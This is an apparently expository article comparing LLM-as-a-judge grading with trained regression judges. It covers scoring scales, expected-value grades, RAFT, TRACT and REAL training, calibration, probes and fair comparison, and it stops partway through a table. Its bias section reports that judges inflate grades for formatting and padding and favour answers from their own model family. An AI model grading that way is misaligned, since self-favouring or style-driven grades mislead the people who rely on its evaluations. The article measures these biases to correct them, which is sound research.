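Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using the written grade instead of the expected value. They had models grade pairs of answers one at a time and checked whether the answer that people preferred got the higher grade, counting a tie as half a point. On a scale from 1 to 9, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the same grade for both answers in 17% of pairs, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters did so in 35%. In these tied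 pairs, the preferred answer had the higher expected value about 70% of the time. Over all pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set, using the expected value raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and the Llama model's from 72.2% to 79.3%. The expected value did better than the written grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

A finer scale doesn't solve the problem of tied grades, because models tend to give the same few numbers however many are available. When Wang, Zhang and Choi switched to a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's written grades tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs. The Llama model's ties fell, but only to 24%.

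Fine scales also make the probabilities harder to read, because a number may take more than one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that graded from 0 to 100 and whose first token was almost always a single digit. A program that read only that token would have recorded an 85 as an 8, and every text would have failed the study's minimum coherence score without any error message. The researchers caught this in a test beforehand and used the written numbers instead. Decimals cause a similar problem. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a model writes 3.8 as "3", then a point, then "8". The probability of the token "3" therefore includes grades that are nearly 4.

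Some models put almost all the probability on one score, which leaves the expected value close to the written number. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) deals with this by calculating the expected value at a temperature of 10, which turns odds of 49 to 1 into about 1.5 to 1. This pulls the scores toward the middle of the scale, so they are more useful for ranking texts than for grading them. The study's prompt also offered the scores as letters from A to E, so that each score took one token.

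### Choosing a scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. The paper measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike Pearson correlation, falls when one set is consistently higher. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100.

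The 0 to 5 scale has only a small lead over 0 to 100, and on the 25 items from MT-Bench, the set of chatbot questions from Zheng and colleagues, 0 to 10 did best. The students changed scales too, and they agreed with each other least on 0 to 10, so the human scores may explain part of the dip there. The study shows more clearly that grades from different scales aren't interchangeable. It compared each model's grades with its own grades for the same texts on the other scales. Agreement averaged 0.949 for judgements of toxicity but only 0.740 for the more subjective MT-Bench answers.

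In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grade its own answers on thirteen scales, some of them deliberately odd, and converted all the grades to a range from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the average converted grade was 97.4 for the scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 for 0 to 10 and 89.9 for 0.74 to 1.48. The comparison included no human scores, so it can't show which scale is best.

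The odd scales help explain why the grades change. In a follow-up test with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini most often gave a 7.0 (58.5% of cases), which converts to 80 out of 100. On the scale from 0 to 5, it most often gave a 5 (78.9% of cases), which converts to 100. Both grades are round numbers at or near the top of their scales, but only the 5 is a maximum. Many of the answers were correct solutions to mathematics problems, so a high share of top marks is not a fault in itself.

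Grades shifted less when the prompt explained what the maximum was for. When the prompt included an instruction to give 7.2 to a fully correct or excellent answer, the share of mathematics grades more than 10 points away from the 0 to 5 result fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where quality is harder to define, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The scale also affected some judges far more than others. Moving from 0 to 5 to the scale from 0.74 to 1.48 shifted 5.3% of grades by more than 10 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A company can avoid most of these shifts by picking a plain scale with round ends, describing the top grade and never changing the scale.

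### Asking for reasons first

Many prompts have the judge explain its reasoning before grading, because this improves models' answers to multi-step problems, though the results for grading are mixed.

When a model writes its reasons first, the grade has to follow from them, and the probabilities of other grades shrink. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Reasoning therefore removes much of the information that makes the expected value useful. When the expected value was used as the grade, the Llama model's accuracy was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. When the written number was used, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with reasoning (85.1% against 84.0%).

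Reasoning can help more when the judge has to choose between two answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. A step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human choices from 58.0% to 65.2%, but raised the other four models' agreement by 2 points or less. The gains were larger on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Claude's score rose from 74.0% to 87.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 76.4%. Checking an attractive wrong answer takes some reasoning, which grading the tone of a friendly email probably doesn't require.

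Reasons are also useful to people who want to know why an answer got a low grade, but they are poor evidence that the grade is right. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human choices in seven languages. The judges' reasons often supported their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts. The company could ask for the number first and the reasons afterwards, which leaves the score probabilities intact, but the reasons would then only justify a number the model had already written.

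### One call or several

The company wants grades for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It can ask for all three in one call to the model, or make three calls and pay for the model to read each answer three times. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main tests because a judge given all the criteria together may show a halo effect.

The grade for one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared grading each criterion in a separate call with grading them all in a single call, using medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria each. For Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the two methods gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria, but only 36% of conversations had the same verdict on every criterion. Random variation can't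 explain this, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. Changing only the order of the criteria also flipped some verdicts.

Telling the judge to keep the criteria separate may not be enough. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a study of judges that handle both images and text, included this instruction in its single-call prompt. Using a single call still affected some models more than others, and OpenAI's o4-mini missed cases where one answer was better on one criterion but worse on another.

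These studies show that the two methods differ, but not that separate calls match people better. Mikhailov and colleagues compared both with human choices using F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that here gives equal weight to each possible verdict. Separate calls made little difference on average when the judges gave only verdicts, and lowered every judge's F1 when the judges also gave reasons. For a company that only wants numbers, a single call is cheaper and may be just as accurate. The company would need to keep the same criteria in the same order, because adding politeness to the prompt later could change the grades for clarity.

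### Tuning a prompt

Whoever sets up a prompted judge chooses the model, wording, scale, output format and temperature, usually by trying several versions and keeping the one that agrees best with people. This is a form of training, although it doesn't change the model's weights. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) did this systematically for judges that compare two chatbot answers. It combined 80 prompts, seven open models, four temperatures and the choice of whether to run each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,480 settings.

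The search had three rounds. Every setting judged 400 pairs, the best 1,200 settings judged 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 of those judged 3,548. The search ranked settings by both price and agreement with people. It cost about $2,000, compared with an estimated $2 million for testing as many settings by the usual methods. Dropping weak settings early cut the number of judgements to about a third. The rest of the saving came mainly from checking individual verdicts against human choices, whereas the usual methods have every judge rank a whole set of chatbots.

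The table shows how the winners did on 3,000 new pairs. People could choose either answer or a tie, so random guessing would match their choice 33% of the time. PandaLM is a small trained judge like JudgeLM, and Arena-Hard is a widely used prompt, run here with GPT-4o mini.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 42% | – |
| PandaLM, 7 billion parameters | 38% | $6.00 |
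| JudgeLM, 7 billion parameters | 42% | $8.60 |
| Arena-Hard prompt | 50% | $1.20 |
| Best small model from the search | 45% | $0.21 |
| Best medium model from the search | 47% | $0.48 |
| Best large model from the search | 49% | $0.48 |

The best large model scored within the margin of error, about one point, of the Arena-Hard prompt at 40% of the price. It also beat both trained judges, but this isn't evidence against regression on human scores, because JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts and neither judge was trained on this kind of conversation.

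The output format mattered almost as much as the choice of model. In the best format, the judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the software used the scores to determine the winner. Including an example in the prompt made large models better judges but small ones worse. Judges also did worse at higher temperatures, and when asked for an explanation or their own answer to the question. Salinas and colleagues note that these conclusions may change for models trained to reason at length, which the search didn't include.

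For a search like this, the company needs one set of human-graded answers to choose the prompt and another to measure how good it is. With 400 pairs, a setting's measured agreement has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so among thousands of settings a few will look 5 points better than they are by chance. A comparison with a regression judge is fair only if both judges were developed with similar effort and data.

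### Formatting, length and the judge's own writing

Prompted judges often reward features that have little to do with the criterion. Soumik measured this with pairs of answers that had the same content but differed in formatting or length. The bias is the share of verdicts for the version with the feature minus the share for the other version, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose the version with the feature.

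| Judge | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The largest bias was toward headings, bullet points and bold type over plain paragraphs. If a judge never declared a tie, a score of 0.76 would mean it chose the formatted version 88% of the time. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked the formatted one 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to measure human preference precisely, but the gap between them and most judges is wide. The bias was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing.

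To test for length bias, Soumik added filler to short answers until they were on average 2.8 times as long. Three of the five judges favoured the padded versions, and Claude slightly favoured the short ones. When the shorter answer was instead a complete answer with its end cut off, all five judges picked the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they don't judge by length alone. The order of the answers hardly mattered, with a bias of at most 0.04 when both answers were identical, and it can't affect a judge that grades one answer at a time. The experiments ran in 2025, and models differ so much that anyone using a newer judge has to measure its biases again.

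Reducing one bias can increase another. Soumik tried nine ways of prompting judges and combining their verdicts. The most successful on MT-Bench asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, ran each pair in both orders, and declared a tie if the two verdicts differed. It raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, at about $0.015 per comparison, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, at about $0.001. But it changed Claude's length bias from −0.12 to 0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to 0.28. No method reduced length bias in all the models. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, running both orders with a plain prompt and declaring a tie when the verdicts differed lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%.

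A regression judge can learn a preference for length from its raters. In the data that Salinas and colleagues used, always picking the longer answer agreed with people 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and on PandaLM's test set it agreed 60% of the time. Some of this preference is reasonable, since longer answers are often more complete, but a model trained on such scores can also overrate a padded answer. Its preference should be about as strong as its raters', whereas ten of the twelve prompted judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured longer answers more often than people did. Likewise, if raters only slightly prefer bullet points, a judge trained on their scores should too.

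Prompted judges may also favour their own writing. Soumik's article does not report the size of this bias, which is hard to measure because the judge's own model may have written the better answer. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared each judge with people and with unrelated judges on the same pairs. In nine of twelve cases, the judge favoured answers from its own model family, especially on overall quality and on how natural the text sounded. A regression judge writes no answers, so it cannot favour its own, but it can still learn to reward one chatbot's style if that chatbot wrote most of the highly rated answers in its training data.

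## Methods that combine regression and language models

Several methods try to combine a prompted judge's ability to give reasons with a regression judge's training to predict scores. Some train a language model to write its reasons and then predict a score. Others leave the language model unchanged and fit a small regression that predicts a score from its verdicts, or from the vectors it computes while processing the text.

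### Cross-entropy ignores distance

Prometheus writes its score as text, and Kim and colleagues trained it with the usual loss for language models, *cross-entropy*. For the score token, this loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the correct score $y^*$:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log p(y^*)$$

Suppose the correct score is 1. One model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1" and 0.4 to "2", and another assigns 0.6 to "1" and 0.4 to "5". Both have a cross-entropy loss of 0.51, although their expected scores are 1.4 and 2.6. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct score, so it doesn't penalize large errors more than small ones.

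*RAFT* (regression-aware fine-tuning), from a team led by Michal Lukasik of Google, uses the squared error of the expected score instead:

$$\ell_{\text{RAFT}} = \Big(\sum_{s} s\,p(s) - y^*\Big)^2$$

The two models now have losses of 0.16 and 2.56. The sum is the same expected value that software can compute from a prompted judge's output, but RAFT also uses it during training. This produces a regression judge that uses the language model's output layer as its head.

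RAFT's loss depends only on the expected score. If the correct score is 3, a model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has a loss of zero. This is harmless for someone who uses the expected score, but a written grade from that model would be off by 2 points.

Squared error is also a good choice for a team that reports correlations, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL*. Let $\mu$ be the average correct score for texts like the one being graded, and let $\hat{y}$ be the judge's output. Then

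$$\text{corr}(\hat{y}, y^*) = \text{corr}(\hat{y}, \mu) \cdot \frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_{y^*}},$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The judge's output affects only the first factor, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $\hat{y}$ equals $\mu$ or rises with it in a straight line. Squared error pushes the output toward $\mu$, so it also pushes the Pearson correlation toward its maximum.

### TRACT: regression with written reasons

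RAFT in its basic form predicts the score immediately, without reasons. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, added them by combining the two losses:

$$\ell = \lambda\,(\hat{y} - y^*)^2 - \log p(c, y^* \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with the text to grade, $c$ is the written reasoning, $\hat{y}$ is the expected score after that reasoning, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the team set to 1. The second term keeps the reasoning coherent. When the team trained first with cross-entropy and then with squared error alone, the model often rambled and never wrote the phrase that the software uses to locate the score.

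Training has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the model on reasoning and scores written by GPT-4.
2. Have this copy write its own reasoning for every training text. Discard the scores it gives and keep GPT-4's.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the new reasoning and GPT-4's scores.

The last two steps are needed because the finished judge has to work from its own reasoning, not GPT-4's. On the training texts, the copy from step 1 had a root mean squared error of 0.12 points when given GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 when given its own. After step 3, the error was 0.45 with either the reasoning the model had trained on or its own.

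The table shows how versions of Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, did on average over four test sets.

| Training loss | Reasoning in the training data | Score used | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Written | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Written | 0.557 |
| RAFT | None | Expected | 0.623 |
| Combined | GPT-4's | Expected | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | The model's own | Written | 0.521 |
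| Cross-entropy | The model's own | Expected | 0.617 |
| Combined (TRACT) | The model's own | Expected | 0.650 |

Much of the gain comes from using the expected score instead of the written one. With the model's own reasoning and cross-entropy training, this switch raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.617. Changing the training loss as well added only another 0.033, for a total of 0.650. The reasoning contributed little, since RAFT reached 0.623 without any. A company that needs only scores could therefore use RAFT and avoid the cost of generating text with each one.

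TRACT also beat the later Prometheus 2, which is built on the same Mistral model and averaged 0.591. TRACT keeps this lead when each judge writes only a few explanations per text. Averaging the scores from many explanations helps judges that use written scores, but barely helps TRACT.

None of this training used human scores. GPT-4 wrote the roughly 100,000 training texts, along with their reasoning and scores, and it also scored one of the four test sets. TRACT's correlation with the target scores was 0.931 on that set and between 0.518 and 0.593 on the other three, where the target scores come from people or GPT-4. The results therefore mainly show how well a small model can learn to grade like GPT-4. A company could replace GPT-4's scores with human ones, but step 1 also needs written reasoning, which human raters seldom provide.

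### REAL: rewarding useful reasoning

TRACT trains the model to imitate all the reasoning in its training set, including reasoning that led to a wrong score. *REAL* uses reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. For each text, the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning, and each one earns a reward:

$$r = -(\hat{y} - y^*)^2 + \lambda \log p(y^* \mid x, c)$$

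Reinforcement learning for judges often gives a reward of 1 for the exact score and 0 for anything else, so if the correct score is 5, predicting 4 earns the same reward as predicting 1. REAL's reward uses the squared error of the expected score, so it can differ between two pieces of reasoning even when both lead to a written 5. If their expected scores are 4.99 and 4.70, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.09.

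The reward depends on the model's own probabilities, so training can improve it in two ways. The weights move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla r\,\big],$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the effect of a small change in each weight. The first term makes reasoning with a high reward more likely. The second improves the predicted score while leaving the reasoning as it is. TRACT's final training round has only a version of this second term. To reduce noise, the software replaces $r$ in the first term with the difference between one piece of reasoning's reward and the average reward of the others for the same text.

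Zhang and colleagues started from a Mistral model trained with TRACT, which had an average Pearson correlation of 0.632 in their tests. REAL raised the correlation to 0.679, compared with 0.641 for the all-or-nothing reward. A reward based on the squared error of the written score reached only 0.634, so the reward has to use the probabilities as well as penalise distance.

Almost all of the improvement came from better reasoning. Without the second term, the correlation was still 0.673. Reducing the pieces of reasoning per text from 16 to 4 mattered more, lowering the correlation to 0.637. Generating so many pieces means that REAL takes a lot of compute to train, and the smaller models in the study needed eight NVIDIA A100 chips.

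REAL scored slightly below TRACT on the test set most like the training data (0.932 against 0.939) and 0.05 to 0.07 above it on the other three. The training data again came from GPT-4. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation was 0.527 before training, 0.626 after supervised training with a combined loss like TRACT's, and 0.710 after REAL. But on FLASK, a test set of 2,000 chatbot answers, the untrained model ranked the answers best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.604, against 0.529 after supervised training and 0.586 after REAL. Training on another model's scores can therefore reduce a large model's ability to rank answers.

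### Correcting a large model's grades

A company that uses a model through a provider usually can't retrain it, but it can correct the model's grades. The simplest correction is linear. If a judge gives 3, 4 and 5 to texts that people score 1, 2.5 and 4, multiplying its grades by 1.5 and subtracting 3.5 removes the error. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) fits a linear correction using a small number of human labels and reports an average improvement in agreement of more than 142% over 29 tasks. This average can be misleading, because a task that starts with almost no agreement can show an enormous percentage improvement.

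Like stretching, a straight-line correction normally leaves the order of the texts unchanged. To improve the ranking, the correction needs more information than a single grade.

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, get this information from the judge's written reasons. They turn the reasons $e$ into a vector $\phi(e)$, taken from the last layer of the judge's own model, and combine it with the original grade $b$:

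$$\hat{y} = w \cdot \phi(e) + a\,b + k$$

The method trains only the weights $w$, $a$ and $k$. It minimises squared error on human scores. It also penalises large weights, because the vector contains far more numbers than a few hundred labels can determine. If $w$ and $k$ are 0 and $a$ is 1, the formula returns the original grade, so in principle the fitted judge can do at least as well as the original on its training data.

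The team fitted the correction on 859 human scores for summaries, from 1 to 7, and tested it on about 6,300 others. For HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, it used 2,030 for fitting and about 1,040 for testing. Each table cell gives the result before and after the correction.

| Judge and data | Mean squared error | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, summaries | 6.35 → 2.63 | 0.317 → 0.323 |
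| Prometheus 2, HelpSteer2 | 2.23 → 1.43 | 0.197 → 0.295 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), summaries | 4.70 → 2.70 | 0.277 → 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), HelpSteer2 | 2.19 → 1.37 | 0.223 → 0.290 |

The errors fell sharply, mostly because the grades moved into the right range. The drop is little evidence that the judge can tell good texts from bad ones. If a judge's correlation with human scores is $r$, its mean squared error is at least $1 - r^2$ times the variance of those scores. For the summaries, an error of 2.63 and a correlation of 0.323 mean that this variance is at most about 2.9. Giving every summary the average human score would therefore produce an error of at most about 2.9, less than half that of the original Prometheus 2.

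In the same study, training Prometheus 2 itself on the same human scores gave higher correlations (0.370 on summaries and 0.336 on HelpSteer2) than correcting its scores did, but larger errors (3.62 and 2.13). An uncorrected 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest correlation on summaries, 0.448, with an error of 5.14. The large model would have been the better choice for picking the best summaries, but the corrected small model was better for estimating the scores people would give them.

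Even 86 human scores for summaries, or 203 for HelpSteer2, were enough to bring the error below that of the original judges. The method also has versions for choosing between two answers. With 680 training pairs, one version raised Prometheus 2's accuracy from 64.8% to 78.3%, but the correct choices in that dataset came from planting serious errors in otherwise fluent answers, not from human judgments. On another dataset, where GPT-4 made the choices, the same version did worse than the original judge when that judge was Llama.

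### Using several criteria to predict one score

In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) prompt OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to return several scores in one call. It rates qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, coherence and fluency from 1 to 5, and also gives an overall score. A small model then learns to predict the human score from these scores. It can be a random forest, which averages many decision trees, or another standard method that trains in under a minute on an ordinary processor. Such a model could learn, for example, that the human raters care about accuracy twice as much as about tone.

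The team compared three ways of using GPT-4.1's output. For the middle column, they corrected only the overall score, using a curve that keeps the texts in the same order.

| Data and measure | Overall score | Corrected overall score | SAJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, Spearman correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| SummEval, typical error in points | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| MT-Bench, accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
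| LLM-Rubric conversations, accuracy | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

On SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human ratings, correcting the overall score removed most of the error but couldn't improve the ranking. Adding the extra criteria improved both. On the conversations from *LLM-Rubric*, where the task was to separate good answers from bad ones, SAJA was less accurate than the uncorrected judge but had a higher F1 (0.62 against 0.58).

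The gains also depended on how finely the prompt divided each quality. When the prompt listed only broad qualities, SAJA's accuracy on MT-Bench was 0.76, slightly below the uncorrected judge's. It rose to 0.86 when the prompt split the quality "accuracy" into parts such as factual correctness and logical consistency. The finer rubric doesn't require more model calls, but somebody has to write it.

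Although Kola and colleagues describe 100 to 500 human labels as typical, the results in the table used 80% of each dataset for training, or 1,280 summaries for SummEval. With a fifth of those labels, the Pearson correlation on SummEval was 0.78, compared with 0.81 with all of them. The method needed far more labels on MT-Bench, where training on about 400 pairs left it no better than chance at ranking winning answers above losing ones.

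*LLM-Rubric* uses the probability of every possible score, which many providers don't reveal. Kola and colleagues tested how much of this information a small regression needs by replacing each set of probabilities with the two most likely scores, weighted equally. The Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.37 with the full probabilities, 0.36 with the two most likely scores, and 0.28 with only the most likely score. Someone without access to the probabilities could therefore ask the judge for its two most likely scores and get nearly the same correlation.

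### Correcting a ranking of chatbots

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *SLMEval*, correct the ranking of whole chatbots rather than the grades of texts. A small version of Llama 3.1 reads two chatbots' answers to the same request and scores each from 1 to 10. Every chatbot $i$ has a weight $p_i$, and it beats chatbot $j$ if

$$p_i S_{ij} > p_j S_{ji},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is its score against $j$. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and have to respect human preferences. If a share $P(i > j)$ of people preferred $i$ to $j$, then

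$$p_i \geq P(i > j)\,(p_i + p_j).$$

Many sets of weights can meet these conditions. The method picks the set with the highest entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which keeps the weights as equal as the conditions allow.

The SLMEval study used 360 human comparisons for each of two writing tasks in a to-do list app. The Spearman correlation between SLMEval's rankings and human rankings was 0.48 for daily pep talks and 0.57 for recommendations. For G-EVAL, the GPT-4 method from 2023, the correlations were 0.41 and −0.55.

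These figures are weak evidence for the method, because the weights can override the judge's scores. If 75% of people prefer one chatbot to another, the preferred chatbot's weight must be at least three times the other's. The other chatbot can then win only if the judge gives it more than three times the score, which rarely happens when both answers are competent. The final ranking may therefore mostly repeat the human preferences used to set the weights. Daynauth and colleagues describe no separate set of human comparisons for testing, and they don't report how the same Llama model ranks the chatbots without the weights. They also ranked only 11 chatbots, and the Spearman correlation of a random ranking of 11 has a standard deviation of 0.32.

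The method also can't rank a new chatbot until people have compared it with other chatbots, but the corrections from Sahoo and colleagues and from Kola and colleagues apply to any new text.

### Predicting scores from hidden states

A language model computes a vector for each input token at every layer before it writes anything. These *hidden states* may contain information about a text's quality that the written grade leaves out. A *probe* is a small model that predicts something, such as a score, from the hidden states. A probe that predicts scores is much like a regression head, except that the language model's weights stay fixed.

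Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this approach Representation-as-a-Judge. Their method gives a small model the same grading prompt that a large judge would get, but doesn't use it to generate an answer. Instead, it pools the token vectors from each layer (averaging worked best) and compresses the result to 50 numbers. It then trains simple classifiers to predict the score from these numbers, and combines up to five of the layers that predict it best.

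The texts were solutions to mathematics and science problems, and the small models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In most cases, the probes were trained on fewer than 100 examples per score level. On a five-level scale, they reached an F1 of about 50% to 60%, usually more than 20 points above the F1 of the grades the same models generated. When the probes only had to separate high scores from low ones, F1 was 80% to 90%.

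The target scores came from DeepSeek-V3, a large model, not from people. The study therefore shows that a small model's hidden states can predict a large model's grades. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates a confident but wrong proof, a probe that copies it perfectly will do the same. The probes' accuracy of 50% to 60% is also too low for them to replace DeepSeek-V3 for detailed grades, though it may be good enough for filtering out weak texts.

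Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, used human labels for four of their datasets, which cover chatbot answers, news summaries and short stories. Their probes choose between two texts. The software shows the model both texts and a sentence such as "the more coherent summary is Choice", once ending in "1" and once in "2". It records the vector of the last token each time. Most of what the two vectors represent is the same, such as the subject and style of the texts, so subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the difference between the two verdicts:

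$$P(\text{first text is better}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\tilde{\phi}_1 - \tilde{\phi}_2)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}_1$ and $\tilde{\phi}_2$ are the two vectors, each minus the average vector for its ending, which removes the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and training finds the weights $w$.

With 5,000 labelled pairs, these probes agreed with people more often than the same models did when prompted. For Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the probes also beat retraining the model on the same pairs. Maiya and colleagues expect retraining to win when there are many more labels, because it can change far more of the model.

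The team also built probes without labels, by finding the direction in which the vector differences varied most. These beat prompting in all but one comparison, so labels can't explain the whole advantage of probes. The unlabelled probes also generalised better to new datasets than the labelled ones. When the team trained a probe on one of the three text-quality datasets and tested it on another, the average F1 was 0.75 for unlabelled probes and 0.64 for labelled ones. Labels helped a probe match the raters of one dataset, but some of what it learned applied only to those raters.

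Both kinds of probe require access to the model's internal vectors, so they work with open models but not with most commercial ones. The probes from Maiya and colleagues also need two passes through the model for each pair and don't produce a score for a single text.

### Soft prompts for one group of raters

The aim can also be to learn the habits of one group of raters. Suppose nurses and patients both rate the company's medical answers. If the nurses mark down any answer without a warning and the patients mark down long ones, one average score would suit neither group.

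*Soft prompt tuning* can fit a judge to each group without retraining the model. A model normally converts the words of a prompt into vectors. A soft prompt supplies vectors directly, and they don't have to correspond to any words. The software places perhaps 20 of these vectors in front of the grading instructions and compares the model's score with the nurses' score. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce the error, as it would adjust the weights of a regression judge.

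For a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, a soft prompt of 20 vectors contains about 82,000 trainable numbers, compared with billions in the model. The company can keep one soft prompt for the nurses and another for the patients and switch between them on a single copy of the model. Unlike correcting a finished grade, using a soft prompt changes how the model processes the text, so it can change which qualities affect the grade.

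Training a soft prompt for each group of raters requires separate human scores from each group, and the prompt will learn a group's mistakes along with its standards. People can't check what a soft prompt has learned by reading it. A written instruction such as "mark down answers without a warning" is easier to check, and it may work just as well if the raters, such as nurses, can describe their scoring habits.

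### Human scores or model size

These methods make it harder to attribute a small judge's success to its size. On SummEval, GPT-4.1's overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with human scores, and those of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.62. When the same type of small model, trained on human scores, corrected each judge's scores, the correlations rose to 0.72 and 0.70. The correction added about 0.1 for each judge, while the large and small judges differed by only 0.02. Part of a trained judge's advantage over a prompted one may therefore come from the human scores it has seen.

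Correcting a judge's grades with a regression on human scores does not always help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted a separate straight line for each criterion to the grades of two fine-tuned judges. For the judge based on Google's Gemma 3, adding more scored texts to the fit raised the correlation with human scores only to a level below that of its uncorrected grades. With fewer than about 40 texts, the correlation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both judges did better when the prompt included texts with their human scores as examples.

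A small regression judge trained on the company's 3,000 graded answers might beat a large prompted judge because of its size, its training or its access to those answers. The company can test whether access explains the difference by letting the prompted judge use the same answers, either as examples in the prompt or to fit a correction that predicts the human scores from the judge's grades for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. If the gap then disappears, the small judge won because of the human scores, and the company could have had the same accuracy without training its own model.

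## How to compare the two fairly

If the company lets its prompted judge use the same 3,000 graded answers as its regression judge, it removes one common source of unfairness. Others remain, and some favour the prompted judge. The company wants to know which judge would do better on the 97,000 answers that nobody has graded, so anything other than the judges themselves that could make the results differ has to be the same for both.

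### The same information

The company should give both judges the same texts. If the regression judge reads the question, the answer and an expert's reference, while the prompted judge reads only the question and the answer, the reference alone may explain any advantage the regression judge has in scoring accuracy. Alternatively, the company can run each judge with and without the reference and compare all four results.

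Published comparisons often involve judges that differ in more than one way. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 judges and notes whether each one used a reference and whether it was trained on human scores. COMET-22, a successor to COMET, used a reference and was trained on human scores, while GEMBA-v2, a prompted version of GPT-4.1 mini, did neither. A gap between those two could come from the reference, the training or the model. COMETKiwi is a better comparison with COMET-22 for measuring what a reference adds, because it was trained on the same human scores but uses no reference, although its backbone also differs.

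A fair comparison also gives the large model the rubric that the human raters used. If the company told its raters that a polite refusal gets at most 2 for helpfulness, the prompt should include that rule.

### The same chance to tune

If a small model trained on thousands of human scores beats a large model given one quickly written prompt, the result depends heavily on that prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models with different prompts and scales. When the models marked answers right or wrong, the prompt rarely changed accuracy much, but detailed prompts made them less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. On a rating task, changing the scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

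A three-way test separates the effect of the human scores from the effect of training a model:

| Judge | Use of the graded training answers |
|---|---|
| Raw prompt | None. The company fixes the wording beforehand. |
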